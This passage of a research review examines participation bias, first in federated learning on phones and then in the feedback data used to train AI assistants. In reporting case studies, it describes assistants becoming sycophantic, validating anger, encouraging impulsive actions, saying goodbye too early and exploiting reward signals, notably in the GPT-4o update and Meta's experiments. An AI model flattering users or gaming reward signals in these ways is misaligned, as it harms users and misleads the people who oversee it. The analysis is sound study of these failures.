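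A simulation can remove one cause at a time. On the keyboard text, uneven availability alone reduced accuracy by 9.5%, and differences in hardware alone reduced it by 0.4%. Yet 14% of chosen phones failed to deliver because of hardware, and only 2.5% because of availability. Slow phones therefore seem to have mattered much less here than at Meta.

One reason may be that Yang and colleagues assigned the availability records and hardware speeds to simulated users at random. Training still took longer for users with a lot of data, but users with slow phones were otherwise no different from anyone else, so losing them removed fairly typical data. Random assignment would also break any link between when people charge their phones and what they type. The accuracy losses therefore come mostly from learning from fewer people, and from some more than others, and are little evidence of the effects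 of participation bias.

The keyboard text and the availability records came from the same people, so Yang and colleagues checked this shortcut by matching each person's text to their own phone's record. The results were close to those from random matching, and the researchers called the difference trivial compared with the effect of realistic conditions. This suggests availability had little to do with what these people typed. But this was one check on one task, and it compared average accuracy, which also obscured most of the harm at Meta.

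Yang and colleagues also used the simulation to test a remedy, q-FedAvg, which gives more weight to devices on which the model does badly. It reduced the variance in accuracy between users of the keyboard app by 10.5% with ideal phones and by 3.7% with realistic ones. The method cannot give more weight to a phone that never sends an update, and Yang and colleagues think the reduction was smaller with realistic phones because q-FedAvg cannot correct bias in which phones are available to choose.

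#### What each kind of study can show

A production experiment keeps the real links between people, their phones and their data, so researchers don't have to guess how strong they are. Meta could only find out that slow phones held more data by looking at real phones. But few organisations can run such an experiment, and outsiders cannot repeat it. Meta also could not vary one property of its users' phones while holding everything else fixed.

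A simulation based on recorded traces can do that, and it can also follow every phone, including those that never take part. Yang and colleagues released their records and code so that others could rerun most of the work. But such a simulation can measure participation bias only if each person's availability and hardware stay attached to that person's data. Avent and colleagues say the biggest obstacle to this research is getting access to a representative set of devices, or to a detailed statistical description of one.

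### When asynchronous training favours fast devices

Several later studies found that asynchronous training can cause the bias that Papaya used it to avoid. In *Empirical Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Devices*, Mohammadi, Symeonidis and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise emotions in speech on five small computers of different speeds. Asynchronous training reached 75% accuracy in about 2,900 seconds, compared with 27,000 for federated averaging. But the two fastest devices together supplied between 62% and 80% of the updates, depending on how much weight the server gave each new one, and the slowest supplied between 4.5% and 8%. If all five had contributed equally, the two fastest would have supplied 40% and the slowest 20%.

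Mohammadi and colleagues divided the recordings evenly, so the slow devices held data similar to the rest. Accuracy on the slow devices still suffered, which they attribute partly to training on outdated versions of the model. The harm is greater when slow devices hold data that others lack. In *Mitigating System Bias in Resource Constrained Asynchronous Federated Learning Systems*, Gao, Mavromatis and colleagues (2024) simulated ten devices that sorted pictures of clothing into ten classes. When the fast devices had pictures of all ten classes and the slow ones had only three, the model did almost as well as when every device had the same mix. When the researchers swapped the data so that the slow devices had all ten classes, accuracy was the worst of any arrangement they tried.

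Average accuracy can hide this just as average perplexity did at Meta. *FedRAW* (Bajpai, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to read handwritten characters, some of which appeared on only a few devices. Accuracy on those rare characters was 16.9% when all devices were equally fast and 2.3% when the devices that held them were slower. Overall accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%. The model did badly on the rare characters even when speeds were equal, so low speed was not the main problem, but it removed most of what the model otherwise learned about them.

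Chang, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* that buffered methods such as FedBuff share the problem because each new version of the model averages updates from only some of the devices. *CoASFL* (2026) reports a similar drift towards frequent participants in a system where devices and server each train part of the model. With 20 devices, the mix of labels moved nearly twice as far from the balanced mix when the devices held different kinds of data as when they held similar data.

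How each system chose the next device to train helps explain why these findings differ from Papaya's. In the five-device experiment, the same machines trained continuously, so a machine that finished ten times as fast could send ten times as many updates. At Meta, a different phone usually replaced one that had finished, and there were so many phones that few would have contributed often. A phone's speed therefore affected when its update arrived and how much weight it got, but had little effect on how many updates its owner supplied.

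*Optimization Trade-offs in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2026) supports this reading. It says an earlier method, AsyncSGD, avoids bias by choosing devices uniformly at random and letting tasks queue on the slow ones. It also says that methods which take smaller steps for staler updates favour fast devices and settle on a biased model. This is a reason for caution about Papaya, because Meta's comparison of distributions showed that the right mix of phones took part, but not whether each had the right influence on the model.

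The proposed remedies suit small groups of known devices better than millions of phones. Chang and colleagues have the server keep the latest update from every device and average them all whenever a new one arrives. For 100 million phones and a 20 MB model, the size Meta used in one benchmark, that would take 2 petabytes of storage, and most of the stored updates would be very old or missing. Bajpai and colleagues let each device hold only one place in the buffer and give more weight to devices with rare labels. That requires devices to report which labels they have, which phone owners may not want.

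### Poor connections

A weak connection can also repeatedly keep a device out of training rounds. In *Hidden in Rounds*, Bashir and Dagiuklas (2026) simulated up to 100 devices sharing one Wi-Fi access point. The main effect was delay. On a saturated network, the estimated communication time needed to reach a target accuracy rose from 6 seconds with 10 devices to 640 seconds with 100.

To look for bias, Bashir and Dagiuklas placed devices at random within 20 metres of the access point. Devices farther away generally delivered less of their data, so the researchers gave them a lower chance of taking part in each round. They compared the resulting models with ones trained at the same average participation rate but with an equal chance for every device. Overall accuracy was similar. But in the busiest networks they reported, with each device's data concentrated in a few classes, the models trained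 with unequal chances were 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate on the class most common on the worst-connected device.

None of these differences was statistically detectable over five runs, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large effect. One 95% interval ran from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 15. Bashir and Dagiuklas suggest that the poorly connected devices held little data that was unique to them. With 100 devices, each class appeared on about 55 of them, and the worst-connected device held only nine images of its most common class. They did not test a case where a class appeared only on poorly connected devices.

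## Finding where assistant users drop out of preference data

When a phone fails to finish a round, the server still has a record of inviting it. An assistant's developer has no list of people who should have given feedback, so to find out who is missing from preference data, the developer first has to decide whose preferences the data should represent.

### Choosing the target population

The target population could be all users, all conversations or everyone the assistant affects.

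If the target population is all users, each person counts once, and the missing users are those who never give feedback. If it is all conversations, each conversation counts once, and the missing ones include most conversations of people who do sometimes give feedback. Suppose Ann has 90 conversations in a month, Ben has 10, and each of them rates one. A developer who counts users has heard from everybody, but one who counts conversations has no ratings for 98 of the 100 and should give Ann's rating nine times the weight of Ben's.

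Counting users can give a different majority from counting days of use, because some people use assistants far more than others. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports a survey in which 92.7% of respondents had used a language model. Of these, 25.7% used one daily and 32.9% several times a week, while 26.7% used one less than weekly or had only tried it once or twice. If "several times a week" means four days, and those who use one less than weekly do so at most about once every two weeks, daily users account for about 54% of all days of use and the occasional users for about 2%. Now suppose 70% of daily users prefer concise answers, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then 48% of users prefer concise answers, but they account for 56% of days of use.

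Assistants also affect people who don't use them, such as people who receive emails that an assistant wrote and patients whose doctors consult one. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, point out that only people who use ChatGPT can use its feedback features. They want companies to discuss the purposes of these systems with the public instead of only collecting preferences about their answers. Collecting more thumbs ratings would not capture non-users' preferences, because non-users never see a response to rate.

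What to count depends on the purpose. A developer setting the default length or tone of answers for everybody has good reason to count people. Counting conversations makes more sense for finding out how often answers fail. Federated averaging is closer to counting conversations, since it weights each phone by its number of examples.

### Seven places to lose a preference

Between a person and the finished dataset there are seven stages, each with a rough counterpart on phones.

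| Stage | Who drops out | Closest counterpart on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the assistant | People who don't use one | People whose phones don't have the keyboard |
| Account type | People on business accounts and in some excluded groups | Phones with too little memory or an old version of Android |
| Consent to training | Users who opt out | Apple users who never opt in, Gboard users who opt out |
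| Reaching a response worth rating | People who give up after a bad answer | Phones with few stored examples |
| Noticing the button | People who don't know they can give feedback | Phones that qualify but never receive a training job |
| Pressing the button | People without the time, interest or a strong reaction | Phones that don't stay idle, charging and on Wi-Fi long enough |
| Surviving filters | People whose feedback looks vague or unusable | Phones whose updates arrive after the round has closed |

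The participation probability is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, given that the person got through the ones before it:

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_7$$

Small differences compound across the seven stages. If people who prefer concise answers are 80% as likely as other people to get through each stage, they are only $0.8^7$, or 21%, as likely to end up in the data. A reward model trained on simple votes between two kinds of answer is off by the log of this ratio, here −1.56. Because the log of a product is a sum, the error splits into seven parts, one for each stage, each −0.22 in this example. A developer who could measure the parts would know which stage to fix first, but the evidence on some stages is thin, and most of it concerns what kinds of people drop out rather than what they prefer.

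### Access and account type

Fewer people now drop out at the first stage. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024, using a sample that matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity. Only 35.7% used a chatbot at least once a week, and men were more likely to than women. The figures in *Large Language Models in the UK* imply that about 68% of its respondents now use one that often. Some of this difference may come from how each survey recruited people. Grosse and Ebert used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they probably missed people who are rarely online.

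Preference data excludes some heavy assistant users because of their account type. The main providers publish their rules in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Microsoft's privacy FAQ for its Copilot assistant.

| Provider | Rule for consumer chats | What the provider leaves out by default |
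|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on them unless the user opts out | Temporary chats; Business, Enterprise and API accounts |
| Anthropic | Trains on them if the user's privacy setting allows it | Incognito chats; Claude for Work and API accounts |
| Google | Trains on them if the Keep Activity setting is on | Temporary chats; work and school accounts may have different terms |
| Microsoft | Trains on them unless the user opts out | Work accounts; Copilot inside Microsoft 365 apps; signed-out users; under-18s; six countries |

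Organisations use API accounts to build the model into their own software, and OpenAI lets them opt in to sharing feedback and other data. Because the organisation makes this choice, one administrator can include thousands of people in the data or exclude them.

Leaving out business accounts removes some people entirely and others only during working hours. Of the 906 regular users in Grosse and Ebert's final sample, 601 used chatbots at work, and 123 of those used them only at work. If all 601 had business accounts, the 123 would disappear from the training data, and the other 478 would contribute only what they ask in their spare time. A developer who counted only users would see a modest loss and miss the large loss of work-related conversations. However, many people use personal accounts for work, and Grosse and Ebert did not report how many of the 601 had business accounts.

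Whether a provider trains on users' data depends mainly on whether they are consumers or organisations, although Microsoft also leaves out people who use Copilot inside its apps with a paid Personal or Family subscription. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, argues that people who cannot afford premium subscriptions have to accept training on their data, while enterprise customers get strong protection. It is right about enterprise customers, but the claim about people without premium subscriptions is too strong for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists the same default for the free plan and the paid Plus and Pro plans, with an opt-out for all three.

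Microsoft excludes six countries: Brazil, China (except Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. Most of the world's speakers of Portuguese, Korean, Vietnamese and Hebrew live in these countries. Microsoft argues in the same FAQ that more diverse conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures. If so, Copilot should learn less about what Koreans or Brazilians want from an assistant, even though it is available in some of the excluded countries.

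### Consent to training

Most providers now train on chats unless the user opts out. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (Christakis, 2026) found that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default. Six months earlier, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) had found the same of six developers, some of which offered no opt-out. Anthropic was the main exception until September 2025. Before then, it trained only on the chats of users who had opted in, as *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reported.

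None of these companies appears to publish an opt-out rate. The best available figure comes from Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Hoovered up as a data point* surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. Only 7% said they had opted out of training, with a margin of error of about three and a half points either way. Malki and colleagues did not mention privacy when recruiting, so privacy-minded people should have been no more likely than others to sign up.

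A 7% opt-out rate can bias the data only to a limited extent. Suppose the share who prefer concise answers differs by 30 percentage points between people who allow training and people who don't. If 7% opt out, an estimate based on the remaining users is off by 0.07 × 30, or 2.1 points. Under an opt-in rule with only 7% agreeing, the same gap would put it off by 27.9 points. Anthropic's switch to opt-out therefore probably made its data more representative, to the detriment of users who never actively agreed.

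That drawback matters because a low opt-out rate is weak evidence of consent. Most of the regular users in Grosse and Ebert's study did not know that companies could train on their data or that they could refuse. Many of Malki and colleagues' respondents thought that opting out would remove their information from existing models. It doesn't, and Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* confirms that data stays in models the company has already trained. The people who opt out are probably those who know most about the settings, and they may want different things from an assistant than other users do.

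Pressing a thumbs button can override a user's choice to opt out of training. If someone who has opted out rates a ChatGPT response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google may use the last 24 hours of a person's chats when they send feedback with Keep Activity off. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, and the commercial version of its page *Is my data used for model training?* extends the exception to business accounts. The data from users who opted out then contain only the conversations they rated, and users who know this rule have another reason not to rate.

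### Reaching a response worth rating

People can only rate the responses they stay to read. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation with an assistant goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, had little experience with complex tasks.

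Most of the experienced users reworded the request and tried again, and some started a new chat or switched to another assistant. Several accepted a flawed answer and fixed it themselves because that was quicker. One stopped giving feedback if the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice, and another dropped a task if it wasn't working after 15 or 20 minutes. All five inexperienced users often gave up.

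When a user gives up after a bad answer, that answer often goes unrated, and the better answer they might have preferred is never generated. In 2023, OpenAI asked ChatGPT users whether a response was better or worse than the previous one, but only after they regenerated an answer. Users who opened a new chat instead did not see the question.

People can also stop using the product. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied an AI coding assistant used by developers at Google. It scored the sentiment of each developer's messages over four weeks and checked whether the developer used the assistant again in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so developers whose messages were more negative were slightly less likely to return. Nam and colleagues don't claim that bad experiences caused this. If bad experiences do drive people away, a team that defines its target population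 as current users would gradually lose unhappy people from the target as well as from the data.

### Noticing the button

Cooper and Zafiroglu ran the main survey on this stage in May 2023. They recruited 526 ChatGPT users through social media, forums for ChatGPT users and developers, and Prolific. They then asked 78 people who had not used any of ChatGPT's feedback features why not:

- 27 did not know about them, and 7 were unsure how to use them.
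- 21 did not have the time or interest.
- 17 were satisfied and saw no need.
- 1 was dissatisfied but thought feedback would change nothing.
- 5 had other reasons.

Of the 78, 34 (44%) dropped out before they could decide whether to press a feedback button. Sharma and colleagues' interviews suggest who such people might be. The five inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback, or said that ChatGPT had never asked for it. They used assistants for medical questions, clothing recommendations and language learning, among other things, while the experienced group mentioned coding, research and writing. If that pattern is general, whole subjects could be scarce in preference data because the people who ask about them don't know they can give feedback.

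Five interviews are too few to establish a general pattern, and "feedback" in that study included corrections that people type into the chat. Interfaces have also changed. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes showed users two answers and asked them to choose one, which is much harder to overlook than a small icon.

### Pressing the button

In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 76% of respondents had used the thumbs buttons at some point. Of those, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Usage logs show much less rating. Nam and colleagues randomly sampled 372 developers who had sent the assistant more than ten requests between March and May 2025. These developers had about 6,300 conversations containing 36,000 prompts, but rated only about 200 responses, which is 0.6% of responses, in 2% of conversations.

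Some of this gap comes from the difference between ChatGPT users in 2023 and Google developers in 2025, and some from faulty memory. But participation bias in the survey probably explains a lot. Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for people who had given feedback, and someone who likes rating responses is also more likely to answer questions about rating them. Three-quarters of respondents were aged 18 to 34, 63% were men and 21% had worked in AI or data science. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their sample does not represent ChatGPT users or even those who give feedback. The survey is useful for learning why people give feedback, but not for estimating how often they do.

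Nam and colleagues also used a language model to classify the sentiment of every prompt that followed a response. The model labeled about 7% of all prompts negative and 1% positive, which gave more than 13 times as many signals as the thumbs did. They checked 50 prompts in each category by hand and found that 85% of the negative labels, 75% of the neutral labels and 69% of the positive labels were right. Because three-quarters of all prompts were labeled neutral, and a quarter of the neutral labels checked were wrong, the true share with some sentiment could be well above 8%.

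Roughly 2,900 responses drew a follow-up that was clearly positive or negative, but only 32 of them (about 1.1%) also received a thumbs rating. The rate across all responses was 0.6%, so developers seem to have been nearly twice as likely to press a button when they felt strongly enough to show it in writing, though these numbers are small and rounded.

Reading sentiment from text also misses some users. It requires a second prompt, so it excluded the third of conversations that had only one. In those, the first answer may have solved the problem or been so poor that the developer left. Nam and colleagues note that part of the negative sentiment comes from the method itself, because people have to write again to get a bad answer corrected but not to say that a good one worked. In *WildFeedback*, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that Sharma and colleagues cite, 38,992 of 1.02 million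 conversations, or just under 4%, contained written feedback.

Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, although the association was weak. Age, gender and other demographic traits made little difference to thumbs ratings. People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Daily users therefore have more influence on the data, both because they see more responses and because they are more likely to use the buttons at all. Both differences are sources of bias if the target population is all users, but only the second is if the target population is all conversations.

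Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 people who had written comments why they did it, and the most common reason was to contribute to AI development. Concern about social or ethical problems was the least common of the five reasons listed, well behind reporting bugs and asking for features. A developer who relied on these comments would hear more about performance than about harm.

### Surviving filters

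Once feedback arrives, developers clean it. Providers publish little about what they discard, so most of the evidence comes from research and from other kinds of software. *On the Automated Processing of User Feedback* (Maalej, Biryuk and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies process app reviews and social media posts, for example by correcting spelling, translating comments and assessing their quality. Most research focuses on English. Translation tools don't cover every language and vary in accuracy across those they do, so feedback from people who write in less common languages is more likely to be lost at this stage.

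Quality filters can have a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues found that even experienced users often wrote vague feedback such as "Improve the flow", and several said they knew what they wanted but couldn't put it into words. A filter that keeps only specific, actionable comments would favour people who are good at describing problems. Thumbs ratings avoid this difficulty because they require no words.

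Sampling rules can exclude people before anyone reads what they wrote. Nam and colleagues included only users with at least ten requests, the median, to avoid people who were just trying out the assistant. This was sensible for their purpose, but it left out about half of the more than 10,000 people who had used the assistant, so their 0.6% describes only the more active half.

Privacy filters remove information that could reveal a bias. Maalej and colleagues recommend attaching demographic data to feedback to show which groups it represents. To protect its users, however, Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID and does not combine it with their other conversations, which makes it hard to tell whether a hundred ratings came from a hundred people or from ten. Google also disconnects reviewed chats from the account, but it keeps related data such as language, device type and location,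 which would allow at least a rough comparison between groups.

### Where the comparison with phones fails

Whether a phone is charging and on Wi-Fi can be correlated with what its owner types, since both depend on who the owner is and how they live, but it doesn't depend on how good any particular keyboard prediction was. Whether someone presses a thumbs button does depend on the quality of the answer. The same person, on the same account and the same day, may rate a terrible answer and ignore an adequate one. Knowing everything about that person would not remove the bias, so thumbs ratings are probably missing not at random, unlike data that is missing because a phone wasn't charging.

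Cooper and Zafiroglu's 78 non-raters provide some direct evidence of why people stay silent. Seventeen kept quiet because they were satisfied and only one because complaining seemed pointless, though most gave reasons that had nothing to do with quality. The closest precedent in the phone systems is Apple's decision not to learn from people's corrections to speech transcripts.

Phones and people also differ in how much they contribute once they take part. A phone trains on the examples it has stored, whether or not its owner found them memorable. Google's next-word model learned from an average of 400 sentences per person. The developers in Nam and colleagues' study wrote an average of 97 prompts in nine weeks but gave only about one rating for every two people. Persuading a missing phone user to take part would add a fair sample of what that person types. But even if every assistant user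 pressed a thumbs button once, the ratings could still come from a biased sample of their interactions.

A phone that misses tonight's training round can also train on the same examples tomorrow, but a person who doesn't rate an answer when they read it probably won't come back to it. In 2023, people who did rate a ChatGPT answer couldn't change their rating later.

Google could not read the text on phones that never took part, so it could not check how that text differed from the rest. An assistant's developer is better placed in this respect, because it already holds the unrated conversations of every consumer who has left training on and can compare them with the rated ones. It may also hold unrated conversations from people who have opted out of training, since opting out does not necessarily stop storage, but its own rules bar it from training on them.

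## Predicting what selected feedback teaches an assistant

Training makes an assistant do more of whatever it was doing when people approved, so a developer who knows which responses attract ratings can often predict what the assistant will learn from them. The outcome depends on who rates, when they rate and what they like in the moment. For example, ratings may come mostly from people who use an assistant for company, or from all kinds of people but only at the end of a conversation. Even people who rate every answer may reward flattery and regret rewarding it a week later.

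If every user rated every response, there would be no errors from who rates or when, which are both forms of participation bias, but people would still enjoy flattery. More representative data can therefore fix only part of the problem. There is much more published evidence on the effects of timing and momentary taste than on the effects of who the raters are.

### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

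Meta AI's users left a heart on about one message in 1,000, by holding a finger on the message and choosing the emoji. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in conversations where people bonded with the chatbot, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing. Most messages with hearts were encouraging, seemed to end the conversation happily, or gave facts the user apparently thought were correct.

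The team chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted who would keep using the chatbot. If the share of a new user's messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The comparison controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it doesn't show that writing messages that earn hearts makes people stay, because someone who enjoys chatbots is likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

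Because hearts were so rare, the team over-sampled them to make up 10% of the reward model's training examples. It then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
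| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% intervals for the two gains are about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on paid annotators' choices. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a drop of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer a typical answer from the original version about 56% of the time.

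#### Tracing the changes to the moments that drew hearts

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. People tend to leave hearts when they have what they came for, which is also when an assistant says goodbye. The user's decision to leave caused both, but a reward model trained on the messages alone learns to predict more hearts for goodbyes. The assistant then started saying goodbye too early. It answered one greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. The version with the most weight on hearts kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

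Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A question keeps a conversation open, and hearts mostly came when conversations closed.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, which fits the encouraging messages that had drawn hearts before training. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where they had already been most common.

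Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model gave low scores even to correct refusals. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly. Meta relied on its separate safety score to counteract the problem, but safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point.

The fall in helpfulness is harder to explain. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, and they attribute the fall to dividing a limited amount of optimisation among more goals. The heart model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so giving hearts more weight did little to encourage accuracy.

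Goodbyes were the clearest sign of a problem but account for little of the gain in hearts. If a goodbye doubles the chance of a heart, adding goodbyes to another 2% of messages should raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must therefore have come from other changes, probably in tone, which removing the word "bye" would not have fixed.

#### What the live test left out

Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the predicted change in hearts correlated at 0.95 with the change measured in live use. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model could help decide which models to release, if Meta also checked helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The correlation shows that the model predicts hearts well, but not that hearts reflect what other users want, because the live test counted reactions from the same kind of people at the same kind of moment as the training data.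 Google's estimates for its query filter had a similar weakness, since they came only from phones that could also have trained it.

Han and colleagues did not compare people who left hearts with people who didn't, so we can't tell from their results whether companionship attracts users who like leaving hearts or produces moments when almost anyone would leave one.

### Why Meta kept user signals out of direct optimisation

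Another team at Meta tried similar signals and decided against training on them directly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. They found several biases in these signals.

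Users often left clarifying questions unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. Suppose someone asks for a travel plan, the assistant asks for the dates, and the user gives the finished plan a thumbs-up. The question improves the plan but gets no rating. A model trained on such ratings tends to give a long answer straight away instead of asking a question.

Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. The same pattern appeared in the Love-reaction study, which involved a different button and product.

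The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied a lot between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation. If 90% of ratings are positive for one task and 50% for another, a reward model can predict ratings fairly well just by recognising the task. This doesn't help in training, where the model has to choose between responses to the same request. Reward models also put too much weight on how happy the user seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the quality of the latest response.

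Nie and colleagues concluded that these biases made the signals too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, when a model can drift over many steps into unusual responses that score well for the wrong reasons. They used the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help rank candidate responses. Existing models write several responses to a prompt, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. A biased signal can still favour the wrong candidate, but only among responses a model has already written. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared alternative responses to conversations Meta had selected.

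The signals were still useful for comparing finished models. In a small study, predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation largely matched the annotator-based reward model on which versions were better. A signal can be good enough to compare models that weren't trained on it but become misleading once models are trained to optimize it.

#### The failure of version 12

The team was also cautious because of an earlier failure. Before releasing a version, it measured how often its reward models scored the new responses higher than the old ones. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% under the reward model for real users' conversations, but only 43.7% under the one for internal test conversations. In a live test, it had almost no effect on how many people used the characters, and a measure of how much people used them fell by 2.9%.

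Version 12 shows that optimizing hard for any imperfect score can make a product worse while the score improves. Nie and colleagues afterwards aimed for win rates of about 60% and treated anything above 65% as a warning. Version 12 is not evidence that thumbs ratings are biased, because those reward models had learned from annotators' comparisons.

Meta's measure of how much people use the characters also has a participation problem. It averages only over people who used them during the test, so a version that drove away casual users could raise it. Meta also reported the number of users, which guards against mistaking such a rise for an improvement.

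#### Checking for unwanted habits before training

Meta's team compared the responses that annotators or reward models preferred with those they rejected, looking at features such as length, emoji and stock phrases. A feature that is much more common among the preferred responses is likely to spread during training. The same check on hearts would have flagged goodbyes in advance as likely to spread.

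It would not catch everything, because some habits spread without being rewarded. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the assistant was copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so they began cleaning those messages too.

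### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-known case of user feedback going wrong. The company finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that this probably made the shift worse.

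#### What the launch tests found

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two responses and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

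Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and reported that users in the A/B test preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version validated people too readily and tried too hard to keep them talking, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

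ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as the update launched. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the version OpenAI had just restored.

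#### What caused the failure

OpenAI blamed the reward signal, but it did not show that unrepresentative raters caused the failure, and it published no comparison between people who press the thumbs buttons and people who don't. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That explanation concerns what people like in the moment. Employees similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked, and that users liked flattery too much.

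The A/B test gives another reason to doubt that unusual raters were the whole cause. It measured whether users came back the next day, which includes users who don't rate responses. If they too were more likely to return, the update probably appealed to more than the people who rate. Return visits are an ambiguous sign, though, since people may return because the assistant is useful, because it flatters them or because they have come to depend on it.

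The users who complained after the launch were also self-selected, so their complaints do not prove that most users disliked the update. Even perfectly representative ratings might have favoured it. OpenAI's case for withdrawing it did not depend on majority opinion, because its published principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test models early. That could reveal problems sooner, but the volunteers would be another unrepresentative group.

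### Ratings before and after regret

Anthropic's ratings data provide better evidence that timing and momentary taste can mislead. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or make personal decisions for them. In one common pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages and the user appeared to send them unchanged.

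Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations with signs that harm had already happened, ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's words or judgements. Users who had acted often expressed regret, and those who had sent a message that Claude wrote said things like "it wasn't me".

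This suggests that some people approve of a response when they receive it but would rate it differently after seeing the consequences. Others never notice the harm, so waiting longer for their rating would not help. But the study didn't follow the same people over time, and it had no ratings of alternative responses to the same messages. It also compared rated conversations only with each other, so it cannot show whether users who gave no rating felt the same way.

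The share of rated conversations with these risks increased between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from changes in who gave feedback. They raise the possibility that better models attract fewer complaints about basic failures. Suppose 600 of 1,000 ratings are such complaints and 50 come from risky conversations, a share of 5%. If the complaints fall by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to about 7%, although the assistant is no riskier than before.

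### How training enlarges a small bias

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on a reward makes an assistant more sycophantic. They started from the ideal end point of training, which reweights each response by $e^{\beta r}$, with a larger $\beta$ for stronger optimisation. Let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. After training, the share of agreeing responses is $E[g\,e^{\beta r}]/E[e^{\beta r}]$, where the averages are over the assistant's responses before training. Subtracting the original share, $E[g]$, gives

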